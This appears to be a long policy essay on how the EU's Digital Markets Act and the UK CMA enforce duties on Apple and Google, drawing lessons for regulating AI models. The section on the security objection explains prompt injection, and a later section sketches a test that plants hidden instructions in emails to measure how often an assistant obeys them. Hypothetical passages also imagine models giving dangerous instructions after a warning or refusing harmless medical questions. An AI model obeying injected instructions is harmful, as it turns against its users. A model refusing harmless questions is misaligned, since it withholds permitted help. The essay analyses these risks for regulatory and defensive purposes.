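Three features of the case probably helped. Anyone with an iPhone could see the screen and describe what was wrong with it, rival browser makers could count their new users and report whether a change had worked, and the remedy did not require Apple to give up a fee. A duty on AI models could have the first advantage if it concerned something on the screen, such as a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

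### Google Search and a results page that keeps changing

The Search case is the closest to AI because the duty applies to the output of a system that Google constantly adjusts. On 7 March 2024 Google sent the Commission a report describing the measures it had taken. According to the European Commission's decision, Google maintained in its second report, a year later, that those measures complied and confirmed that it had not changed them further. Google took the same position in its third report, in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*.

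Google's public account, *An update on our compliance with the DMA*, reports more than 20 modifications to Search over about a year, including new formats for comparison sites and the removal of a feature that showed flight information. The two accounts can both be true if most of the modifications were among the original measures. But a large number of changes is poor evidence of compliance, because none of them has to address the part of the page that breaks the rule.

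The Commission compared how Google treated its own services with how it treated rivals. A comparison site could have an enhanced box in the results. Google's product unit had one too, along with a "Products" tab at the top of the page and a preview page showing prices, ratings, shipping costs and return policies. No individual rival had a tab. Google had removed some links to Google Maps but kept the buttons for directions and addresses, which opened Google Maps.

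Google's main defence relied on the DMA's definition of search results, which allows any format, including direct answers. Google argued that a box of hotel offers was therefore simply a modern search result, not a separate service it could favour. Google also wanted evidence about what users thought they were using.

The Commission looked instead at what each box does. A box of commercial results becomes a separate service once people can use it to filter and compare competing offers on the page with a view to buying. For other kinds of query, a box becomes a separate service when people can use it to do something on the page that is unrelated to searching the internet. For example, typing "play solitaire" into Google brings up a working card game. The source of a box's contents can also show that it is separate. Google wrote the card game itself and fills its sports box mostly with licensed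 data, so neither comes from a search across all websites.

On this test the Commission found nine favoured services, covering shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games. It took much the same approach in deciding which rival services were "similar", comparing their tasks and functions. Google said a rival was similar only if users would treat it as a substitute, which would have required the market analysis of ordinary competition law.

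Tests of this kind still apply after a product is redesigned. For hotel searches, Google renamed its "Comparison sites" tab "Place Sites", and the new name did not change the analysis. A duty on AI models would have the same advantage if it were defined by behaviour.

The procedure was slow. The Commission sent four requests for information in 2024, and Google answered the first in five instalments between 4 June and 19 August. They met ten times between April 2024 and July 2025. The preliminary findings of March 2025 had already described how Google could comply, either by removing the extra functions or by giving rivals the same prominence.

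Google says it submitted more than 40 proposals on this one duty. Republic World's *Google Reportedly Tests Changes to Search Results Ahead of EU Fine* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Google was about to test another, which would give rivals more prominence in searches for hotels, flights and restaurants. PPC Land cited a search specialist who had been seeing comparable formats for about two years. More than 20 comparison sites complained in December 2024 that Google's changes fell short, and 18 industry and consumer groups wrote to the Commission's president in March 2026 to demand a decision.

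In its decision, the Commission found that Google was still in breach, although it described Google's tests in the press release as "substantial progress towards compliance". The two statements are consistent because the Commission judged the results page that users had, not the versions Google was testing. The same principle would be important for AI, where a company will nearly always have a better version in testing.

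The DMA requires negligence for a fine, and on this point the Commission concluded that Google "could not have been unaware" of the breach, partly because Google had suggested in June 2024 that removing certain designs could address the concerns. The suggestion is fair evidence, but using it this way gives companies a reason to be less frank. An AI company that tells a regulator how it might fix a dangerous behaviour also admits that it knows about the behaviour.

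### After the 60-day order

The fine was less than half a day of Alphabet's revenue, or about €530,000 for each of the 868 days the breach lasted. The fines on Apple and Meta were a similar share of their turnover. The Commission counted it in Google's favour that this was among the first decisions under the DMA. If Google ignored the order, the daily penalties for delay could be about 90 times that €530,000.

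Google rolled out a new results page on 8 September 2026, about two weeks before the deadline. The page highlights one specialised search engine at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. A carousel of hotels, airlines or restaurants appears below them, without features such as real-time prices. The timing suggests the threat of daily payments influenced Google more than the fine did, though the tests had begun months earlier and Google may have been ready to launch anyway.

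Google complied under protest. It told Reuters that this was the largest reduction in quality in its history (Foo, *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*). It also said that tests on millions of Europeans had shown a high level of dissatisfaction, and that earlier DMA changes had cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that all these figures are Google's own.

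Google also designed the page. The order let it raise its rivals' prominence, remove its own, or choose anything in between that treated the two equally. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a better layout was available, and Google has an interest in showing that the rule is harmful. But others have raised similar concerns. On the day of the decision, rail, airline and hotel groups welcomed the finding but warned that Google's planned solutions could favour online intermediaries over the companies that run the trains and hotels. Their statement, CER's *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (2026), is only a prediction, but it shows that "third parties" do not all have the same interests, and that a remedy that helps Booking.com can hurt a hotel.

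The decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the parts of Google Search in which a language model writes the answer. Google launched AI Overviews in several EU countries in March 2025, the same month as the preliminary findings, so an important part of the product changed during the case. The European Commission says that Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to these features and that talks will continue.

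Google's rivals are preparing to sue for damages, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026). The finding of a breach should help them, but it does not quantify their losses.

### Courts and trade pressure

The first court cases under the DMA were about which companies and services it covers. In 2024, the General Court upheld the designation of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and held that competition case law does not automatically apply to the DMA. Meta won in part. The court upheld Messenger's designation but annulled the one for Facebook Marketplace, which the Commission had by then removed from its list. Euronews' *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules* (2026) reports that Apple lost its case on 8 July 2026. Apple had argued, among other things, that its app stores for different devices are separate services.

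What the duties require is less settled. Apple asked the General Court in July 2025 to annul the steering decision. Google said after the July 2026 fines that it was weighing an appeal. In late September it announced appeals against two separate specification decisions, on search data and Android. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes Google's objection that the decisions would force it to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization" and weaken security on Android.

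An appeal does not suspend the duty to comply. A company that wants a pause has to persuade the court that waiting for judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reports a similar warning from Google. This default is valuable for AI because an appeal can easily outlast several generations of models.

Google also objects to the procedure, complaining in Alphabet's *DMA Public Consultation* (2025) that a company under investigation never sees the Commission's whole file. Its outside lawyers can read the evidence in a data room under restrictions, but its own staff can't. In the Search case, the lawyers had access to the room for about two weeks. An AI regulator would face a harder version of this problem. It would want to keep its test questions secret so that companies could not train their models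 on them, but a company facing a fine would want to see the questions its model had failed.

The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. All three companies it has fined are American, and Meta's head of global affairs said the changes the Commission wanted were like a multi-billion-dollar tariff. After the July 2026 fines, AFP's *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026) warned of rising tension with the United States. President Trump threatened to investigate what he called the "robbing" of American companies, according to Foo.

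There is little evidence that this pressure explains the small fines. The Commission said they were small because the law was new, and it went ahead with the Google decisions despite the threats. A European regulator of AI should expect similar pressure, since most of the leading developers are American too.

### Whether the law works

In April 2026 the European Commission concluded that the DMA was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment. Its review lists a number of effects after two years:

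- Makers of alternative browsers have reported a surge in use since the choice screens appeared.
- More than 40 companies, mostly small and medium-sized, use the new tools for moving personal data between services.
- Alternative app stores have opened, and other messaging services can now connect with WhatsApp and Messenger.
- A significant share of users withhold consent when a gatekeeper asks to combine their data.

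These changes are real, but most of them show that people have new options, not that the markets have become competitive. The evidence also comes largely from gatekeepers' reports, businesses that hoped to benefit, and the Commission's own monitoring. The Commission was in effect assessing its own work, though it admitted that enforcement problems had slowed progress.

PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data* reports a finding by University of Antwerp researchers, published in July 2026, that the DMA had moved roughly six million EU users to Firefox while Google kept about 90% of the search market. Six million users is a large gain for a small browser, but it is a little over 1% of the EU's population. Firefox also normally sends searches to Google unless the user changes the setting, so a choice of browser can work as intended and still leave the search market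 almost unchanged.

The study covers a period before Google introduced its new results page and before it had to share search data under the July 2026 decision. It is therefore good evidence that the early remedies had little effect on search, but not evidence about the later ones. The critics' figures are no more neutral than the Commission's. Google, whose conduct the law restricts, told the review that the DMA had cost European businesses €114 billion.

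The Commission also argues that acting case by case under competition law would have taken much longer. It opened its earlier investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010 and reached a decision in 2017, compared with 28 months for nine services under the DMA. This comparison somewhat overstates the DMA's advantage, since the Commission already knew a great deal about Google's results page by 2024. Even so, the difference is large, and the browser case was closed after only 13 months.

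None of this shows what would have happened without the law. A regulator of AI models could better judge a rule's effect, at little cost, by measuring how often models break the rule before it comes into force. Without that measurement, the company and the regulator could each choose their own baseline.

### Patterns likely to recur with AI models

The most common problem was that companies complied formally but defeated the purpose of the duty. Apple allowed links but put a warning sheet in front of them, and Meta asked for consent but charged people who refused. Similarly, an AI company with a duty to warn users about dangerous requests could have its model print the warning and then give the dangerous instructions anyway.

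Companies also made a series of partial offers. Each new version needed a fresh assessment, during which the disputed terms or design could stay in use. An AI company could likewise respond to every failed test with a new model that failed slightly less often, leaving the regulator with results for a version that nobody used any more.

Much of the argument was about the meaning of ordinary words such as "free", "consent" and "similar". A company whose model was forbidden to give "dangerous" advice would dispute that word too, arguing that any library has the same facts.

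Google obeyed an order but told its users that the order had made the product worse. An AI company could similarly make its model refuse harmless questions about medicines and blame the regulator for each refusal.

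## What regulatory dialogue and specification decisions show

Most questions about compliance with the DMA never become formal cases. By April 2026 the European Commission had opened only seven breach investigations and four specification proceedings, although gatekeepers had a long list of duties for each designated service. The Commission describes constant dialogue with gatekeepers and third parties as its "primary method" of enforcement. An AI regulator would probably rely on dialogue too, because companies would know far more about their models than the regulator.

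### How the talks work

The gatekeeper proposes a way to comply, and Commission officials question it, ask for data and collect the views of affected businesses. The officials then explain what they think is missing, and the gatekeeper revises its proposal. These discussions started in November 2022, 16 months before the first duties applied. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies the DMA review, officials have also held hundreds of meetings with businesses that hoped to benefit from the law, to advise them on which requests it covers.

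After the gatekeepers file their annual compliance reports, the Commission holds public workshops where outsiders can question the gatekeepers. About 1,800 people registered for the six workshops in 2025, each lasting between half a day and a day. Participants generally found the workshops useful but complained of evasive or incomplete answers.

The Commission also runs an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, which received 152 submissions in its first two years. Several led to an investigation or contributed to one. A similar channel could be even more useful for AI, because a company's engineers can know that it skipped a safety test, while its users can't.

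Dialogue led Google to stop requiring a Gmail account to use Android or YouTube, and led Apple and Google to work out a way for users to move their data between iPhones and Android phones. Neither change affected the fees and rankings that the companies fought over in the formal cases, so these successes are little evidence of how well dialogue works when a lot of money is at stake.

Outsiders see little of this process. The European Commission admits that it could tell third parties more about the talks and what gatekeepers change afterwards. According to its staff document, gatekeepers often don't mention that an improvement came from the DMA. Respondents to the review objected to heavy redactions in the public summaries of compliance reports, and some called the reports self-serving. Even national competition authorities asked for earlier and fuller information.

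Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who depends on Apple's store may fear retaliation for complaining about Apple. An AI regulator would have another reason, because publishing an unfixed weakness in a model would help attackers. But once a company has fixed a problem, neither reason justifies hiding what it agreed to do about it.

### From talks to a binding text

If talks stall, or the technical questions are too complex to settle informally, the Commission can turn to specification. It can open proceedings on its own initiative or at a gatekeeper's request. By April 2026 no gatekeeper had made such a request, despite complaints that the duties were unclear. Perhaps gatekeepers preferred vague duties because they leave much more room to argue than a specification does.

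The Android case shows how the procedure works. The Commission opened the case on 27 January 2026 and sent Google draft measures on 27 April. It published the draft and asked outsiders whether the measures would work, whether anything was missing, whether developers could realistically use them and whether the deadlines were reasonable. According to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), comments could not be confidential from Google, which had the right to read and answer them, but the Commission would not publish them. The Commission adopted the final decision on 16 July, 11 days before the six-month limit.

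The six-month deadline is much shorter than the 28 months of the Google Search case, partly because the Commission only has to work out what the company should do next, not prove what it did in the past. The six months also exclude earlier talks with the company. The Commission's parallel decision on search data, for example, followed two years of talks with Google. Some respondents to the review thought the deadline led to too many information requests and too little time to answer them.

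### The Apple decisions and withheld features

The Commission adopted its first two specification decisions on 19 March 2025. Both concerned Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires gatekeepers to give access to operating-system features. One decision ordered Apple to open iPhone features that smartwatches, headphones and similar devices need, such as quick pairing, fast data transfer and notifications on a watch. The other covered developers' requests for access, and required Apple to share more technical documentation, keep developers informed and follow a more predictable timetable.

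Apple has been introducing the changes in stages. By December 2025, developers could test the new pairing and notification features in a trial version of iOS, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Apple has also asked the General Court to annul both decisions.

The decision on handling requests is the more useful precedent for AI safety. A regulator could write a similar procedure for researchers who report dangerous behaviour in a model. The company would have to acknowledge each report within a few days, say whether it could reproduce the behaviour, and give a date for a fix. An inspector could check compliance by reading the correspondence.

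Apple has also kept some features from European users. In June 2024 it announced that Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and a tool for controlling an iPhone from a Mac would not reach the EU that year. It blamed the DMA's interoperability duties. Apple Intelligence arrived on European iPhones in spring 2025. Later that year Apple delayed live translation through its AirPods in the EU, again citing the DMA.

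Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay like this reflects real engineering work, legal caution or an attempt to turn users against the law. Withholding a feature works against the aim of a competition rule, which is to give people more choice. But a delay may be what the legislature wanted from a safety rule, if the company uses the time to test a model it would otherwise have released untested. An AI regulator would therefore need to ask what the company did during the delay.

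### What rival assistants get on Android

About 60% of European mobile users have an Android phone, where Google's assistant, Gemini, can do things that other assistants can't. The decision of July 2026 is meant to end that advantage. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on AI services lists 11 features that Google must open, grouped by what an assistant needs at each stage of a task.

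| Stage | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own spoken wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to apps' data on the device | Search data that apps and the user have agreed to share | Yes |
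| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions unprompted, based on the screen, location and similar signals | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps in a background window, as a person would | Yes |
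| Actions | System integration | Change phone settings, such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use AI models already installed on the phone, on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

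An assistant that can't perform one of the stages is of limited use. If a user asks a rival assistant to order the items on a shopping list, the assistant has to hear the request, find the list, open the supermarket's app and keep running while the user reads something else. Gemini can already do all of this, so a rival would be at a disadvantage if any stage remained closed to it.

Some conditions apply to all 11 features. Google must provide access free of charge, both on its own phones and on other manufacturers' Android phones, and that access must be as effective as the access its own services get. It can't require a rival to be the phone's default assistant to get access. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must offer that function to others at the same time.

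The American think tank ITIF (2026) called the general measures in the April draft "de facto public utility regulation". The comparison is reasonable, since regulators often require the owner of a network to serve its competitors on equal terms. But the objection is to what the measures require, and it would not apply to a safety duty, which would not require a company to share anything with its competitors.

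Google must open the features in the next major release of Android, and no later than 1 August 2027. The only exception is letting several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time, which can wait until 1 August 2028. Google has been under the general duty since March 2024, so rivals will have waited nearly three and a half years for most of this access. Not all of that time counts as delay, because some of the features are newer than the duty.

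### What changed between April and July

In Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the legal scholar Alba Ribera Martínez compares the final measures with the April draft. The draft listed 13 features and would have let any app contribute to Android's own proactive suggestions. The Commission dropped that item, but rivals can still make their own suggestions.

Ribera Martínez counts 12 surviving features, while the Commission counts 11. The difference seems to come from a draft item on integration with Google's own services. She thinks this item was renamed "features for access to resources", but the Commission uses that phrase as the heading for a group of three features. The Commission covers access to Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps under structured integration.

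The biggest change is that Google may now require rivals to be certified before they use five of the features. To be certified, a rival must show that it meets standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, and each application must be answered within four weeks. Independent certifiers will also assess applications, but Ribera Martínez points out that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals.

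Google may also suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant is doing something that can immediately harm users. The measures do not specify how strong the evidence must be. Ribera Martínez notes that Google's existing system for disabling harmful apps has a record of false alarms.

This differs considerably from the 2025 Apple decision. There, the Commission held that a gatekeeper could not decide which companies benefit from the duty. It also rejected trust as a reason for refusing access, because nobody outside the company can verify it. The new conditions include whether a developer keeps up with newly discovered AI vulnerabilities, which comes close to making access depend on whether Google trusts the developer. Ribera Martínez considers the two decisions inconsistent. She offers two explanations, the likelier being that the Commission sees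 an AI agent that can operate other apps as riskier than a pair of headphones.

She describes the arrangement as enforced self-regulation, a scheme proposed by Ayres and Braithwaite. But here Google writes the rules for its competitors rather than itself, so it has a reason to make them too strict. The Commission will therefore have to check for needless hurdles as well as missing safeguards.

### The security objection

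Apple (2026) argued against the April draft in a 38-page response. Its main worry was that an assistant able to read the screen and operate other apps is a valuable target for attackers. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page that the assistant will read. The assistant may then follow those instructions instead of the user's. If the assistant can open a banking app, the attacker may not need to break into the phone.

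Apple thought the draft relied far too much on consent screens, since few people can judge how a dozen permissions across several apps will interact. It also complained that Google would have no way to exclude a developer it knew to be acting badly, and that the Commission was redesigning an operating system after less than three months' work.

Apple had a stake in the outcome because it was fighting its own specification decisions under the same article, and a strict precedent for Android could later affect the iPhone. But the risk of prompt injection is real, and the Commission appears to have accepted part of Apple's argument. Certification and suspension give Google ways to exclude bad actors, which Apple had said the draft lacked. The Commission also says that users decide which assistants may use each feature and that EU privacy and cybersecurity law continues to apply.

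Certification covers most of the features that let an assistant act, which makes sense because a deceived assistant can do the most damage through them. But it does not cover ambient data, so an uncertified assistant could receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen if the user agreed. Apple had singled out that kind of access as something attackers want, and the decision to grant it still depends heavily on the consent screens that Apple criticised.

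Apple proposed instead that rival assistants send their requests to a trusted agent built into the operating system, which would check them and carry them out. This could well be safer, but Apple's agent would see every request its competitors made and decide which to grant. It would be hard to prove that the agent treated Gemini's requests the same way as Apple's own.

On balance, the final decision has stronger safeguards than the draft. Apple's objections do not show that opening Android is too dangerous, because Gemini already has these powers and faces the same attacks. But opening the features increases the number of companies that have to defend against those attacks, and some will do it badly. How much security the decision provides will depend on the certification terms, which Google has not yet had to publish.

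### A numerical standard for search data

On the same day, the Commission adopted a second decision, on Article 6(11), which requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines. Google's first version of the dataset left out 90% to 100% of unique search queries, and there was little demand for it. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page on search data sets out what Google must provide instead.

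The decision specifies the anonymisation step by step:

1. Google removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, and breaks up each person's search history so that nobody can readily link two queries to the same user.
2. It deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as passwords and street addresses.
3. It generalises or deletes records until every user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

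The third step uses k-anonymity, where *k* is the minimum group size. In this decision *k* is 1,000, and the Commission says that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. If only 400 people in a small town searched in Finnish on a tablet, Google could combine the town with its neighbours until the group was large enough, or leave the queries out.

Providers of AI chatbots that offer search can receive the data, but they may not use it to train general-purpose models. Each recipient has to pass an independent audit before it receives any data, another within six months, and then at least one a year. Google may charge the cost of sharing plus a reasonable return. Sharing starts in January 2027.

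The Commission will review the measures every two years. It could reopen the decision sooner if, for instance, a new test showed that someone can identify users after all. A duty on AI models would need a similar clause, because a safeguard that stops today's attacks may fail against next year's. This power would be most useful if the regulator named in advance the tests that would trigger it. Otherwise the company could argue for months about whether the change was material.

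### Which duties a regulator can check

The two July decisions contain duties that differ in how objectively compliance can be checked. A program can check whether every group has at least 1,000 users, and it would give the same result whoever ran it on the same data. Android's certification conditions include being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and two competent inspectors could easily disagree about whether that condition is met.

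Even a checkable duty has limits. Counting the people in a group does not prove that nobody can identify them, because a person may still reveal who they are in the words of a query. The search-data decision therefore also requires the deletion of rare terms and restricts what recipients may do. The count makes one part of the duty easy to enforce, but someone still has to judge whether the whole arrangement protects people.

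The final Android measures, issued in July, leave more to judgement than the April draft did. For wake words, the draft required Google to create or open an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to call on another. The final text only requires Google to give rivals "the ability to enrol a sound model", the file that recognises the wake word. Google must still provide documented APIs where relevant, but it has more freedom to choose how invocation and action features work.

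Ribera Martínez prefers the April wording because a developer can call an API from outside and see whether it behaves as documented, whereas the Commission will now have to test whether rivals get results as good as Gemini's. She is right that this takes more work, but a company can provide the required API and make it slow or unreliable, much as Apple allowed links and then put a warning in front of them. A duty based on results would cover this. The best approach is to require the result and specify a test for it.

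To test whether an assistant is "adequately hardened", a regulator would first have to decide which risks are "key". Prompt injection would certainly be one. The regulator could then plant hidden instructions in 1,000 emails on test phones, ask the assistant to summarise each email, and count how often it followed the instructions, for example by forwarding a bank statement. If none of the attacks worked, the true success rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who reached a million phones could still succeed as many as 3,000 times.

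The regulator would also have to decide how many attacks could succeed before an assistant's protection was no longer "adequate". The test would need to include ordinary tasks, because an assistant that refused to open any email could resist every attack without being useful. The regulator would need to retest when the developer changed the underlying model, even if the product kept its name, because the earlier certificate would be weak evidence about the new model.

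In the Android case, the regulator can run the same attacks on Gemini and a rival assistant and check whether the rival does any worse. This would not show that either assistant is safe, but it would stop Google from demanding a level of security that its own product doesn't reach. Regulators can't rely on such a comparison for most safety duties. Two models can be equally dangerous, so for a rule against helping people build weapons, the regulator would have to set an absolute limit and defend it.

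### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work for problems. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the information and procedures they need to complain, and steps in when they do. They argued that Congress often seemed to neglect oversight because it sensibly preferred fire alarms, which take less effort and direct its attention to problems that matter to someone.

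The DMA uses both. Workshops and the whistleblower channel are fire alarms, while information requests and the Commission's own monitoring are patrols. Ribera Martínez thinks the Android decision moves towards patrols, mainly because outsiders will see less. The draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of five kinds of progress report as each fell due. The final measures require this only for the final report on each feature, and Google has to supply public versions of the others only if the Commission asks. A developer who could have spotted a mistake in a monthly report may now learn of it only after Google has finished building the feature.

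The loss matters more on Android than it might elsewhere, because the rival AI companies have skilled engineers and a strong interest in the result. They are best placed to warn of problems, but can't comment on plans they haven't seen.

An AI regulator would receive fewer useful complaints and have to do more of its own monitoring, but it could do that monitoring with less work. A program can send a model 10,000 test questions overnight and compare the answers with last week's, while finding out why Google's engineers designed an interface as they did takes meetings and documents. Automated testing only works for duties that a program can check. For other duties, the regulator would need people to read the answers, and it would soon have too few staff to do so.

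### Whether the regulator can keep up

The Commission already seems short of staff for the DMA. Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act* reports that many members of the European Parliament complained of slow procedures and too few people, and that their draft resolution called for a significant increase in staff. The workload is large. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries* reports that the full search-data decision has 1,130 numbered paragraphs of reasoning and more than 1,300 footnotes. The Commission adopted it on the same day as the Android decision.

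Certification and independent audits move some of the work outside the Commission. But the Commission still needs specialists who can tell a good audit from a bad one, and AI companies want to hire the same kind of people. If it can't find them, it will end up relying on the company's explanation of its own product.

Reliance of this kind is one route to regulatory capture, and long private talks add to the risk because officials hear from the company far more often than from anyone else. Most of the changes to the Android measures between April and July favoured Google, which got later deadlines, more freedom over technical design, fewer public reports and a say over which rivals qualify. Security concerns could explain the certification scheme, and realistic engineering timelines could explain the later deadlines, but neither explains the reduction in public progress reports.

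Political pressure could have a similar effect. In *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, Küsters finds that the Commission's overall DMA activity rose by 18% after President Trump's inauguration, while formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%. Records of stakeholder workshops fell from 12 to 4. Küsters interprets this as a retreat from active enforcement. The figures are consistent with that, but the Commission takes so few formal decisions that a handful can change the percentage a lot. In July 2026 alone, it adopted two specification decisions and imposed two fines on Google.

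The Commission could make capture easier to detect by publishing the comments it receives, with confidential details removed, and stating which argument led to each change in a draft. For the search-data decision, it published the final measures first and the reasoning later, so outsiders could at first see what had changed but not why. An AI regulator that kept its test questions secret would have even more reason to explain its decisions promptly, because outsiders would have less independent evidence to check them against.

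## The UK's conduct requirements for AI features in Google Search

In June 2026 the CMA imposed its first three conduct requirements, all on Google's search engine. Two of them cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written parts of Search. These two requirements are a working example of a regulator setting duties in advance for the output of one company's generative AI product.

The CMA had designated Google in October 2025. Google accounts for more than 90% of UK searches, according to Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* (2026). The CMA published drafts on 28 January 2026, then imposed the Publisher requirement on 3 June and the Fair Ranking requirement on 17 June. Each takes effect after six months, so the Publisher requirement has applied since 3 December 2026 and Fair Ranking will apply from 17 December. (The third requirement gives legal force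 to a tool that Google already offered for moving users' data.)

Both requirements mainly protect website owners, whom the CMA calls "publishers". The term covers anyone who puts content on the web, from a national newspaper to a plumber with a website. Google would not break either requirement merely because an AI Overview gave someone dangerous medical advice.

### Fair ranking, including inside AI answers

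The binding text is the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 17 June 2026. It covers the "organic" (unpaid) results that Google shows to people in the UK. Google's duties apply to the ordinary list of links, the links inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, and how high an organic result appears compared with an AI feature.

Google must rank all of these by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". It must not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has some other deal with it, has opted out of AI use or has exercised legal rights against it. Google must also apply the same criteria to its own products as to equivalent products from other companies.

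For Google's own features, the duty concerns where they appear on the page. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* give the example of Google's flights box. Google may fill the box entirely with its own data, but it has to position the box using the same criteria it uses for everything else. The EU's Google Search case went further, because the Commission objected to what Google's boxes could do as well as where they appeared.

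Several businesses asked the CMA to define "objective". Its decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, says the plain meaning is clear enough. That seems optimistic given the EU's long arguments over what "free" and "similar" mean, especially for AI features, where Google may use different technical means to rank links.

### Six weeks' notice or three

Google must publish enough information for publishers to understand how it ranks results. It must also announce any "material change" in advance, and the length of notice depends on whether publishers can do anything about it:

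- If publishers can act to avoid or reduce the effect, Google must give at least 30 business days' notice, or about six weeks.
- If they can't, but the change may shift rankings significantly and Google can explain it, Google must give at least 15 business days' notice, or about three weeks.

Both notice periods end when the UK rollout starts. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives examples of past changes. Google's policy against sites that hijack the browser's back button would have needed 30 days' notice, because a site can remove the offending code. The 2019 introduction of BERT, a language model that helps Google interpret queries, would have needed 15 days' notice.

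Google does not have to announce minor everyday improvements, reveal the signals behind its ranking scores or publish anything that would help people manipulate results. It can also leave out information if publishing it might significantly harm its business, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why.

Because the notice requirement refers to whether Google can explain a change, a change could move rankings sharply and still need no notice if publishers could not respond to it and Google could not explain it. Engineers often can't explain exactly why a machine-learned system behaves differently after an update. This gap may be small in practice, since the CMA expects Google to explain only what is changing and why, and Google could usually say that it had replaced one model with another to improve its answers. But the wording gives Google a slight incentive not to look hard for an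 explanation.

### New features and early tests

Google argued that it cannot know where a new feature belongs on the page until people have used it. The CMA therefore allows an exemption for up to six months after Google introduces a feature in the UK. During that time, Google may depart from its duty to treat its own products by the same criteria as everyone else's, but only as far as strictly necessary to test the feature and collect data. It must still comply with the rest of the requirement.

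Google had asked for the exemption to cover improvements to existing features, and to be able to extend the six months just by notifying the CMA. Under the final terms, it needs the CMA's approval in both cases.

Under these terms, it matters whether a feature is new or an improved version of an old one. Google can use the exemption for a new feature without asking, so it has a reason to call its features new. If it launched a "new" AI feature every six months, some part of the page could always be exempt. The CMA would at least find out, because Google must report how long each feature departed from the duty and hand over internal documents about the tests.

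The requirement does not cover tests before launch, as long as Google limits them to "a small subset" of UK search traffic. The CMA set no percentage, but Google must report the highest share of traffic it used for such tests for each material change, so the CMA can see whether that share is growing.

### Fifty complaints about one change

Google must give publishers a clear way to tell it that a material change is distorting a market. If at least 50 different publishers complain about the same change within 30 business days of the end of its rollout, Google has to pass the details to the CMA within another 15 business days. Brands owned by the same company count separately.

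If the fiftieth complaint about a change arrives six weeks after Google finishes rolling it out, the CMA might not receive the report for another three weeks. By then, Google may have changed its rankings again. The CMA can also raise a change on its own initiative, without waiting for 50 complaints.

Google had proposed the threshold of 50 complaints on similar issues. The CMA kept the number but dropped the similarity condition. It excluded complaints about the stated purpose of a change, or solely about one publisher's position relative to another's. If a report suggests real harm to a market, the CMA expects to discuss remedies with Google rather than go straight to an investigation.

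Publishers can ask Google to reconsider a penalty that its staff imposed manually, and the CMA expects a proper answer within 14 business days. A publisher that Google has manually removed from its index must also have access to a separate dispute procedure. The CMA suggests Google could extend the one it already runs under the DMA.

### Guidance that Google may depart from

The interpretative notes describe what the CMA thinks would comply. Google can take another approach if it can show the CMA that this approach meets the requirement itself. It could therefore propose a different way of handling penalty appeals, but it could not shorten the notice periods, which are in the binding text. The CMA can update the notes as the technology changes.

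This arrangement suits a product that changes quickly. The notes give Google a fairly safe way to comply, and a company that thinks it has found a better way has to provide evidence for it.

By law, the CMA must keep reviewing whether Google complies, whether the requirement is effective, and whether to change it, revoke it or take enforcement action. The requirement lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA extends or ends Google's designation.

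Google's reporting duties for Fair Ranking are in the CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026). Google must name an officer responsible for compliance and supply a written plan within a month. The officer then submits reports every six months for the first year and every year after that. They must include:

- Google's internal policies, how it monitors and enforces them, and the results of any audit;
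- each material change, with its purpose, the date of the announcement and the date of introduction;
- changes that Google decided were not material, with its reasons in outline;
- the number and nature of complaints about each material change, even when fewer than 50 publishers complained;
- how often Google missed the 14-day standard and how often publishers won their disputes over removal.

The list of changes that Google judged not material is probably the most useful item. Without it, Google could avoid giving notice of a change by judging it not material, and the CMA might never find out. The officer must also declare that they have taken reasonable steps to make sure the report is complete and accurate.

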